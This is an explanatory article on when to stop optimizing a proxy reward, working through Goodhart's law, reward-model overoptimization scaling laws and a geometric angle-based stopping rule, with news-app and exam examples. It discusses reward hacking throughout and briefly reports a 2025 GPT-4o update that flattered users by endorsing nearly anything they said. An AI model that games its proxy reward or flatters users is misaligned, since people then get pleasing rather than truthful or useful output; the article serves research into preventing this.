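# When to stop optimizing a proxy reward: stopping rules and their regret guarantees

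## What does it mean to stop optimizing a reward early?

In reinforcement learning, a machine, called the agent, takes actions and receives a number, called the reward, for each one. Training changes the agent so that it receives more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For a language model, an action is producing the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens.

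A reward has to be something a computer can calculate, and most of what people want from an AI system is not, so developers optimize a stand-in. Similarly, a school wants its pupils to understand the subject, but understanding is hard to observe, so teachers reward good exam marks. Understanding is the true reward (R0 in formulas) and the exam mark is the proxy reward (R1). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example. Knowledge and marks normally go together, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without improving understanding. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start to aim at it.

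Training on a proxy reward often improves the true reward at first, but past some point the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. This pattern is called Goodharting, and the point where the true reward starts to fall is the turning point. Stopping early means deliberately giving up some proxy reward in the hope of keeping the true reward near its peak.

Engineers already use "early stopping" to mean ending training before a model overfits, that is, before it begins to memorize its training examples. They detect overfitting by testing the model on examples they held back, but this test does not detect Goodharting. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert explains that an over-optimized model really does improve at the proxy, even on held-back examples, while the proxy diverges from what users want. The lecture's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI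 released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would endorse nearly anything a user told it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users had outweighed the main rewards in training. The update had done well on offline benchmarks and in trials where users compared versions.

### Language models, distance and best-of-n

Developers usually give a language model a reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model before this last step is called the reference policy. In the standard recipe, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 10*, the training maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference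 policy.

KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy π has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of a policy that samples from the reference policy until an answer falls in a chosen subset. If that subset has probability p under the reference policy, the divergence is −log p, so ten nats correspond to selecting one answer in about 22,000.

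Best-of-n needs no further training of the language model. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means more optimization. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is usually given as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this is an upper bound, not the exact value. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. By the same formula, best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach 10 nats.

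### The rise and fall, measured

Overoptimization was well known before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required far more human judgments than anyone wanted to pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate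 Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model of finite size to capture, and the gap in size imitates that.

The gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas fitted it. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy, and set the gold score of the reference policy to zero. Then

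- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and then declined more gradually.

For best-of-n, the gold score is R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). (A figure caption in Gao and colleagues' paper mislabels the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score.) At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold score is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d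 = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). If the formula held everywhere and its constants were known, one could simply compute α/(2β) and stop there.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain in gold score, and the same later loss, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method is little help in setting one for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty, which many developers rely on as protection, made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but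 did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues liken this effect to early stopping, but warn that it may depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new proxy k times along the way. If α and β stay the same each time and distances add up, the gold score gains an extra βd log k. By the same calculus as before, the peak is then k times as far out. They extrapolated this result from the formula and did not test it, but it describes the main alternative to stopping, which is to repair the proxy and continue optimizing.

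A gold model is only a model of human labels, and people sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, these curves therefore don't show any loss from the gap between the gold model's scores and the true quality of the answers.

The same shape also appears in later work with other methods and newer models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A weaker AI judge marked each answer against a checklist, and a stronger judge checked the model every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score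 peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%.

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n still picks the best answer in its sample. The paper also credits Khalaf and colleagues (2025) with identifying other shapes, including a true reward that falls from the start and one that falls and then recovers. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors line up with the behaviour that optimization favours, which can be described geometrically for reinforcement learning.

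### Signal, threshold and promise

A stopping rule has three parts: a signal to monitor during training, such as the KL divergence or the proxy reward; a threshold, the value of the signal at which optimization must end or ease off; and a guarantee about the true reward if the threshold is right. A fixed KL budget of 10 nats has a clear signal and threshold but by itself provides no guarantee. Another approach is to have human raters check the model periodically and to stop when their ratings decline, which measures the true reward more or less directly. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this approach simple but expensive in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

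An invented example helps distinguish kinds of guarantee that are easy to confuse. A pupil drills past exam papers for up to three weeks, and the exam mark rises every week. The teacher does not know whether the pupil will later need to solve standard problems or unfamiliar ones, so the true reward could be the pupil's score on either type. The best possible course of study for standard problems would score 10 on them, and a different course would score 6 on unfamiliar problems.

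| Weeks of drilling | Standard problems | Unfamiliar problems | Lower score | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A teacher who promises that the true reward will never fall during training must stop after week 1, since skill at unfamiliar problems drops in week 2. The promise doesn't guarantee that the pupil will improve by any particular amount, so a teacher who never starts the drilling also keeps it.

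The second promise is that the worst case is as good as possible. The teacher takes the lower of the two scores at each stopping time and picks the time when that lower score is highest, which here is week 2. In symbols, the rule maximizes the minimum of J_R(π) over all rewards R in a set of candidates, where J_R(π) is the average total reward that policy π collects under R. The promise doesn't cover any skill the teacher leaves out of this set, and including many far-fetched candidates can hold the pupil back unnecessarily.

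Regret is the true reward of the best possible policy minus the true reward of the policy obtained. The third promise is that regret stays below a stated number. If that number is 4, the teacher may stop after week 2 or week 3, even though skill at unfamiliar problems has fallen from 5 to 2 by week 3. A regret bound limits the final shortfall but allows true reward to decline along the way. It guarantees nothing if the stated number is larger than any possible shortfall.

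Proofs about real methods show the difference. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measured regret against a chosen comparison policy, scoring each policy by how often its answers beat those of the reference policy. They proved that best-of-n is optimal by this measure when n is well chosen. The method still gets worse when n grows too large, and ruling out that decline required a modified version of best-of-n and a separate proof. Karwowski and colleagues prove all three kinds of result for a single stopping rule, each under different conditions.

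### Two approaches and the number they both need

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues treats rewards as vectors and assumes that the developer can name an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each training step, the rule measures the proxy reward gained per unit of distance the policy has moved. Training stops once this ratio drops below a threshold computed from θ, because some true reward within the bound could then be falling.

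Moskovitz and colleagues study language models whose reward combines several component scores, for instance one for wording and one for whether a reply has the right intent. Each component stops being useful at a different value, so no single stopping time suits them all. Their method trains under constraints that tie each component to that value, and enforces them with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights adjusted during training. Training continues throughout, but it no longer pushes a component that has reached its limit. The evidence for the method is experimental, and no theorem guarantees its effect on the true reward.

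Both approaches set their threshold from a quantity that depends on the true reward, which nobody can observe. The angle θ bounds a distance to R0, and a turning point is by definition the value past which R0 falls. The peak at α/(2β) also depends on the true reward, because Gao and colleagues could fit α and β only by scoring answers with the gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues say that they rely on some access to the true evaluation. The calibration method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does too, since it needs true scores for a sample of answers before it can set n. Some researchers have tried to find a limit from other information. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that ties the KL budget to the amount of preference data.

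If the threshold θ is larger than it needs to be, training stops too soon and the developer loses some true reward. If θ is smaller than the real angle, Karwowski and colleagues warn that the outcome can, in the worst case, be as bad as with no stopping rule. But the rule requires only one number about the true reward, and they suggest that expert judgment, though too costly to use as the training reward, might be enough to estimate it.

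## Why does true reward rise and then fall while a proxy is optimized?

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point in a region with flat boundaries and each reward as a direction. Training on a proxy traces a path through this region, and true reward can begin to fall when the path reaches a boundary and has to turn.

In an invented example, a news app shows one article at a time, choosing from three kinds. Its developers train it on clicks, the proxy reward. The true reward might be either what readers learn or advertising income.

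| Reward per article | Sensational | In-depth | Routine notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (proxy) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Learning | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Advertising | 5 | 0 | 1 |

### Policies as points in a polytope

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities τ(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
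- a distribution μ over starting states;
- a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γ^t.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The expected return J_R(π) is the average discounted total reward of policy π under reward R. The news app has one state, three actions, and a discount factor of 8/9, chosen to give whole numbers.

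The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

η^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The entries of an occupancy measure always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 9 for the app. The measure is (3, 3, 3) if the app picks articles uniformly at random and (9, 0, 0) if the app shows only sensational articles.

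Each entry counts the discounted number of times the policy collects the corresponding reward, so the expected return is a dot product:

J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} η^π(s, a) R(s, a) = η^π · R.

The random policy, for example, collects 3×6 + 3×5 + 3×1 = 36 clicks. When there are many states, a policy can affect the return in complicated ways, but all of that complexity is in the step from π to η, because the return is linear in η.

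Not every list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. No entry can be negative, and the visits to each state must match the ways of getting there:

Σ_a η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a) for every state s′.

These are linear equations and inequalities, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. It has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For the app, it is a triangle with corners (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9). In general, the corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

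Every point in the polytope also corresponds to some policy, which can be recovered by dividing each entry by the total for its state: π(a | s) = η(s, a) / Σ_{a′} η(s, a′). (Karwowski and colleagues print an extra factor of 1 − γ here. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives the correct formula.) Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear programme, and at least one corner attains the maximum.

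### The angle between two rewards

We can measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between it and the true reward, which doesn't depend on their size. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work as well. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

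The angle still needs to be corrected for changes to the reward that don't affect how policies rank. For example, adding 100 clicks to every article in the app would add 900 to every policy's return and leave the ranking unchanged, but it would change the angle between clicks and learning. Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave show why shaping preserves the ranking. Over a long run, each +γΦ(s′) cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) of the next step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

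Karwowski and colleagues remove these shifts by projecting each reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. They write the projection as M_τ, since it depends on the transition probabilities. The directions it discards are exactly the potential-shaping terms. The projected angle θ is the angle between what is left of the two rewards:

cos θ = (M_τR0 · M_τR1) / (‖M_τR0‖ ‖M_τR1‖).

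For the app, projecting means subtracting the average of the three numbers from each. Clicks become (2, 1, −3), learning becomes (−1, 3, −2) and advertising becomes (3, −2, −1). Each has length √14, and the dot product of clicks with either of the others is 7. The cosine is 7/14, so both possible true rewards are 60 degrees from the proxy. Without the projection, the angle between clicks and learning would have been about 39 degrees.

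An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and an angle of 180 degrees means the rankings are reversed. The proxy in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that equals the true reward plus a constant is at angle zero. The angle is undefined for a reward that rates all policies equally, because its projection is zero.

Whenever the angle between the proxy and the true reward is above zero, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2022 for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that it includes all small variations of some policy, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result. It need not hold for a finite set of policies. An imperfect proxy therefore nearly always leaves room for a harmful change, and whether training makes such a change depends on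 the path it takes.

### The path of steepest ascent

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the feasible direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior of the polytope, that direction is M_τR1. Moving a distance d along it changes the true reward by d ‖M_τR0‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between M_τR0 and M_τR1. If θ is below 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy therefore increases the true reward until the occupancy measure reaches the boundary.

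In the app, the path starts at the random policy and moves in the direction (2, 1, −3). The app shows fewer notices and more of everything else until it shows no notices. The path has then reached an edge of the triangle and has to turn. From there, the only way to gain more clicks is to replace in-depth articles with sensational ones.

| Point on the path | Occupancy measure | Clicks | Learning | Advertising |
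|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | (3, 3, 3) | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| No notices left | (5, 4, 0) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Sensational only | (9, 0, 0) | 54 | 9 | 45 |

If the true reward is learning, it rises from 18 to 25 and then falls to 9, half the untrained app's score. It keeps rising throughout if it is advertising instead. Both rewards are at the same angle from the proxy and improve equally until learning peaks, so the developers could not tell the two cases apart from the clicks.

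With more states, the polytope has more dimensions and many more faces. After each turn, the path follows the projection of the proxy onto the face it has reached. Each new direction may lower the true reward or raise it again, so the true reward may have more than one peak.

Late turns are more dangerous than early ones because the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the app, the first stretch gains 14 clicks over a distance of √14, or 3.74 per unit, and the second gains 4 clicks over √32, or 0.71 per unit. Karwowski and colleagues prove the general result by contradiction. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so that line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it instead.

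The proxy gained per unit of distance equals ‖M_τR1‖ cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between the path and the proxy. As the gain shrinks, ψ grows. True reward can fall only where the path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, which requires θ + ψ > 90°. On the first stretch ψ is zero, so θ would have to exceed 90 degrees. On the app's second stretch ψ is about 79 degrees, so even a proxy only 12 degrees from the true reward could cause a fall. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a fall, since θ + ψ is 139 degrees for both learning and advertising, and only learning falls. Karwowski and colleagues base their stopping rule on ψ because it can be computed from the proxy alone.

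### How closely does training follow this path?

Karwowski and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that most training methods roughly follow steepest ascent, because it resembles gradient-based optimization. Müller and Cayci describe the path more exactly for training that penalizes distance from a reference policy. As the penalty weakens, the best policy traces a smooth curve through the interior of the polytope and reaches the boundary only in the limit. This curve is also a path of steepest ascent, but under a different measure of distance, so it bends near the boundary instead of turning sharply at it.

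The difference affects where the peak lies. In the app, this kind of training picks each article with probability proportional to e^(clicks/c), where c is the strength of the penalty. As c shrinks, learning rises to a peak of about 21.7 instead of 25, when 8% of the articles are still notices, and then falls towards 9 as before. The curve no longer has a sharp corner at its peak.

Karwowski and colleagues draw similar curves for a process with two states and two actions, whose polytope is also two-dimensional. They train on two proxies, one of which lies halfway between the true reward and the other. True reward falls late in training only for the more distant proxy, because its best policy is at a different corner of the polytope. (Their main text describes the more distant proxy as the closer one, but the rewards listed in their appendix show otherwise.)

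A small error in the proxy can move the best policy to a distant corner of the polytope, so the damage depends on the polytope's shape as well as on the angle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching a goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then stay in an ordinary state for a very long time before it can try again. The proxy also gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. An agent that maximizes this proxy stays at the intermediate state forever, where it collects an average of M/20 per step.

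### How common is the fall?

To estimate how often true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small decision processes of four types:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, in which the agent moves or waits and the run ends at either of two opposite corners;
- "cliff" grids with sides of 2 to 9 cells, in which an agent walking beside a costly edge slips over it half the time;
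- processes with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities;
- binary trees with a depth of 2 to 9, in which half of the leaves end the run and the others lead back to the root.

They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99, and set between 10% and 90% of the rewards to zero. For each process they drew two random rewards, R0 and R′, and took R0 as the true one. They then made ten proxies by mixing the two as (1 − t)R0 + tR′, with t from 0 to 1. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so the proxies ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated.

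The experiments varied the optimization pressure in two ways. The first, maximal causal entropy, adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, and a smaller bonus means more pressure. The second, Boltzmann rationality, calculates the best return available after each action, then picks better actions with higher probability. More pressure makes the best action more likely to be chosen. The experiments tested each proxy at 27 levels of pressure.

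The researchers measured the fall by what they call the normalized drop height. They rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop is then the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure:

drop = max_λ J_R0(π_λ) − J_R0(π_1),

where λ is the pressure, from 0 to 1. It is positive if optimization went too far and zero if full optimization was best. (The 2023 preprint by Karwowski and colleagues prints the subtraction the other way round.) For learning in the news app, where the best possible score is 45 and the worst is 0, steepest ascent gives a drop of (25 − 9)/45, or 0.36.

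The drop was positive in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, though small drops were much more common than large ones. The data points amount to far fewer independent trials, because each proxy is counted twice, once for each way of varying the pressure, and each set of ten proxies shares a process and a true reward. The percentage also depends on the mix of proxies, and would presumably be higher with fewer near-perfect ones. The experiment shows that the fall occurs in many kinds of process without anyone designing the proxy to cause it, but not how often it occurs with proxies that people choose on purpose, which are not random mixtures.

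### What predicted the size of the drop?

The main experiment changed too many things at once to separate their effects. Karwowski and colleagues therefore ran further tests on random processes, mostly with 8 to 64 states, and varied one property at a time.

| Property | Correlation with the size of the drop |
|---|---|
| Projected angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Sparsity of the reward | −0.09 |
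| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| How deterministic the process is | 0.03 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |

The angle was the best predictor, as the geometry implies, but it explained only about 8% of the variation. The news app example makes this less surprising, because two true rewards at the same angle from the proxy had opposite outcomes. A higher discount factor, which gives distant rewards more weight, was associated with slightly larger drops. The number of actions had a correlation of −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, although Karwowski and colleagues call its effect surprisingly significant.

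The number of states made no detectable difference. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem will also matter in larger, more realistic settings, but random processes of this size are weak evidence about language models.

The true reward also tended to peak at lower optimization pressure when the angle was larger (a correlation of −0.34), so a stopping point that suits a good proxy tends to come too late for a poor one.

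## How does an assumed angle between two rewards give a stopping point?

Developers can compute the angle ψ between a training step and the proxy, but not the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore assume an upper bound, θ, on the second angle. They treat any reward whose projected angle from the proxy is at most θ as a candidate for the true reward, and stop training before the first step that could lower at least one candidate.

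### The test for a single step

Suppose a training step would change policy A into policy B. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues says that at least one candidate gives A a higher return than B if and only if

(J_R1(π_B) − J_R1(π_A)) / ‖η^B − η^A‖ < sin θ · ‖M_τR1‖.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved in the polytope of occupancy measures. It is at most ‖M_τR1‖, the length of the projected proxy, with equality only if the step points in the same direction as the projected proxy. A step is therefore risky if it gains less than a fraction sin θ of the most it could gain over the same distance. That fraction is 17% for θ = 10 degrees, 50% for 30 degrees and 87% for 60 degrees.

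To prove the theorem, let d be the step η^B − η^A. As explained earlier, the proxy gained per unit of distance is ‖M_τR1‖ cos ψ, so dividing both sides of the theorem's inequality by ‖M_τR1‖ gives cos ψ < sin θ. Since sin θ = cos(90° − θ) and the cosine decreases as the angle grows, this is equivalent to θ + ψ > 90°. We still need to show that some candidate falls exactly when this condition holds.

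- Suppose a candidate R0 falls. Then R0 is more than 90 degrees from d. The angle from R0 to d is at most the angle from R0 to the proxy plus the angle from the proxy to d, which is at most θ + ψ. So θ + ψ > 90°.
- Suppose θ + ψ > 90°. Take the projected proxy and rotate it by θ directly away from d, in the plane that contains them both. The result is a candidate at an angle of θ + ψ from d, so the step lowers it. (If θ + ψ is more than 180 degrees, a smaller rotation gives a candidate that points exactly opposite to d.)

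Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. At 180 degrees, sin θ is zero, so the rule would treat a step as risky only if it lowers the proxy. But the candidate rewards would then include the proxy's opposite, which falls whenever the proxy rises, so a step the rule treats as safe could lower the true reward.

### Turning the test into a rule

Corollary 1 applies the test to a whole training run. Training should stop at the first policy whose next step gains less than sin θ · ‖M_τR1‖ per unit of distance. For steepest ascent, the procedure is:

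1. Start from a random policy, and compute its occupancy measure and the projected proxy.
2. Among the directions of length 1 that stay inside the polytope, find the direction t that gains the most proxy reward.
3. If no direction raises the proxy, or if R1 · t < sin θ · ‖M_τR1‖, stop and convert the occupancy measure back into a policy.
4. Otherwise, move along t as far as the polytope allows and return to step 2.

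The published pseudocode reverses the comparison. In both the preprint and the ICLR 2024 version by Karwowski and colleagues, the loop continues while R1 · t is at most sin θ · ‖R1‖, which would allow the risky steps and forbid the safe ones. The pseudocode also uses the proxy's length before projection, which can be larger than the projected length and so set the threshold too high. The corollary and their forum post explaining the rule both have the correct inequality.

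The corollary contains a different misprint, again in both versions. It requires every candidate to satisfy ‖M_τR0‖ = θ, which sets a length equal to an angle. The surrounding text makes clear that the candidates should all have the same fixed length m. Fixing the length doesn't change how any candidate ranks policies, and it prevents a candidate from dominating the comparison just because its numbers are large.

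If training starts in the interior of the polytope, its first stretch runs straight along the projected proxy. This stretch passes the test for any θ below 90 degrees, so steepest ascent always reaches the boundary before the rule stops it. In the news app, the first stretch gained 3.74 clicks per unit of distance and the second gained 0.71. If θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.866 × 3.74 = 3.24, so training stops where the two stretches meet. Learning is then at its peak of 25, and advertising is also at 25 but would have reached 45 if training had continued. Any θ between about 11 and 90 degrees gives the same stopping point.

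The test compares only the two ends of a step. Steepest ascent moves in straight lines, so a reward that is no lower at the end of a step can't have peaked partway along it. Real training follows a bent path, and developers who save policies too rarely can miss a peak. Suppose the news app's developers compare only the random policy with the fully trained one. The app has gained 18 clicks over a straight-line distance of 7.35, or 2.45 per unit, which is above the threshold of 1.87 for θ = 30 degrees, so the step passes the test. As the theorem implies, no candidate reward is lower for the final policy than for the random one. But some candidates peaked in between and then fell, which the test would have detected if the developers had also saved the policy at the turn.

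### An example with three moves

Suppose the projected proxy has length 1, and steepest ascent makes three moves of length 1 in the same plane. The moves are at 0, 40 and 75 degrees to the proxy, all turning the same way. The proxy gain on each move is the cosine of its angle. The table also shows two possible true rewards of length 1, each 30 degrees from the proxy. One is on the side the path turns away from, and the other is on the side it turns towards.

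| Move | Angle to proxy | Proxy gain | True reward tilted away | True reward tilted towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 40° | 0.766 | 0.342 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 75° | 0.259 | −0.259 | 0.707 |

If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5 and training stops after move 2. If the true reward is tilted away from the turn, it has gained 1.208 by then, and move 3 would reduce that gain to 0.949. If it is tilted towards the turn, stopping gives up a further gain of 0.707. As with learning and advertising in the news app, we cannot tell from the proxy gains which case applies.

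If the assumed angle θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.866 and training stops after move 1. A reward tilted 60 degrees away would have lost 0.174 on move 2. But if the real angle is only 30 degrees, assuming 60 forgoes some true reward whichever way that reward is tilted, because both rewards in the table rise on move 2.

The stopping point changes only when θ crosses certain values. All three moves are allowed if θ is at most 15 degrees, two if it is between 15 and 50 degrees, and one if it is between 50 and 90 degrees. In this example, a developer who knows only that θ is between 20 and 45 degrees would therefore stop correctly, after two moves. On a path with many short stretches, the stopping point would be more sensitive to θ.

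### Is this the best place on the path to stop?

Every step before the stopping point passed the test, so none of them lowered the policy's score under any candidate reward. The lowest of these scores therefore never fell, so no earlier policy on the path has a better worst case.

Ruling out later policies requires the path to be concave, which means that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one step to the next. Once this gain is below the threshold on a concave path, it stays below, so every later step lowers at least one candidate. Without concavity, still no candidate falls before the rule stops, but the rule may stop too soon, because a risky step might lead to safe steps that more than make up for it.

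Steepest ascent is always concave, so training methods that roughly follow it should be nearly concave too. A researcher who had studied the same geometry for a PhD doubts, in a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post, that this applies to language models. The researcher's reason is that reinforcement learning on them is probably very unlike direct ascent through the polytope.

According to Corollary 1, the stopping point on a concave path has the best worst case of any policy on the path. This is true of the three-move example, where the candidate tilted furthest away from the turn always has the lowest total and also loses the most on each later move. But when a path turns in more than one plane, the candidate whose total is about to fall may not be the one with the lowest total. The lowest total can then keep rising after the stopping point, so a later policy can have a better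 worst case.

This can happen in a news app with four kinds of article, which earn 7, 5, 3 and 1 clicks. The discount factor is 11/12, so the entries of each occupancy measure add up to 12. Steepest ascent drops the least-clicked kind first, then the next, and finally shows only the most-clicked kind. The last column of the table gives the smallest gain since the start among all candidate rewards that are within 20 degrees of clicks and have the same projected length as clicks.

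| Point on the path | Occupancy measure | Clicks | Clicks gained per unit of distance on the next stretch | Smallest gain of any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 48 | 4.47 | 0 |
| Three articles left | (6, 4, 2, 0) | 68 | 2.83 | 18.79 |
| Two articles left | (8, 4, 0, 0) | 76 | 1.41 | 22.96 |
| One article left | (12, 0, 0, 0) | 84 | – | 23.78 |

The threshold is sin 20° × 4.47 = 1.53, so training stops with two articles left. Continuing would lower the return under some candidate rewards, because they score the second article slightly higher than the first. But the return under those candidates had already risen more than under the others, and continuing raises the smallest gain from 22.96 to 23.78. The path is concave, so concavity is not enough to guarantee the corollary's claim. Karwowski and colleagues give no separate proof of the corollary, and in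 their discussion they call the stopping point worst-case optimal only "in a certain sense".

A weaker statement does hold for steepest ascent. For every later policy on the path that the rule rejects, some candidate reward is higher at the stopping point. The polytope is convex, so a straight line from the stopping point to the later policy stays inside it. The proxy reward can't increase faster along that line than along the next step of steepest ascent, where its rate of increase is below the threshold. By Theorem 1, some candidate reward is therefore lower at the later policy than at the stopping point.

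### Searching all policies instead of one path

Proposition 4 of Karwowski and colleagues concerns the policy with the best worst case in the whole polytope, rather than only along the optimization path. The worst case is taken over rewards within an angle θ of the proxy, as before, but now they must also have the same projected length as the proxy.

Adding a constant to a reward shifts its total, so comparing the totals of different candidates requires a common zero point. Projecting the occupancy measure as well as the rewards provides this zero point. In the news apps, every candidate then scores zero at the random policy.

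The projected occupancy measure can then be split into two parts. Let p be its component along the projected proxy, which is negative if it points the opposite way, and let q be the length of the part perpendicular to the proxy. Unless the policy scores very badly on the proxy, the worst candidate is the proxy rotated by θ away from the perpendicular part, and its score is

‖M_τR1‖ (p cos θ − q sin θ).

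Dividing by cos θ does not change which policy scores highest, as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. The first term becomes ‖M_τR1‖ p, which is the proxy return apart from a constant. The best worst-case policy therefore maximizes

J_R1(π) − κq, where κ = tan θ · ‖M_τR1‖.

Karwowski and colleagues also write this objective as p − κq, which is correct only if the projected proxy has length 1. The penalty κq discourages changes in behaviour that do not earn proxy reward, because a candidate can differ most from the proxy on those changes. The penalty is zero when θ is zero and grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees.

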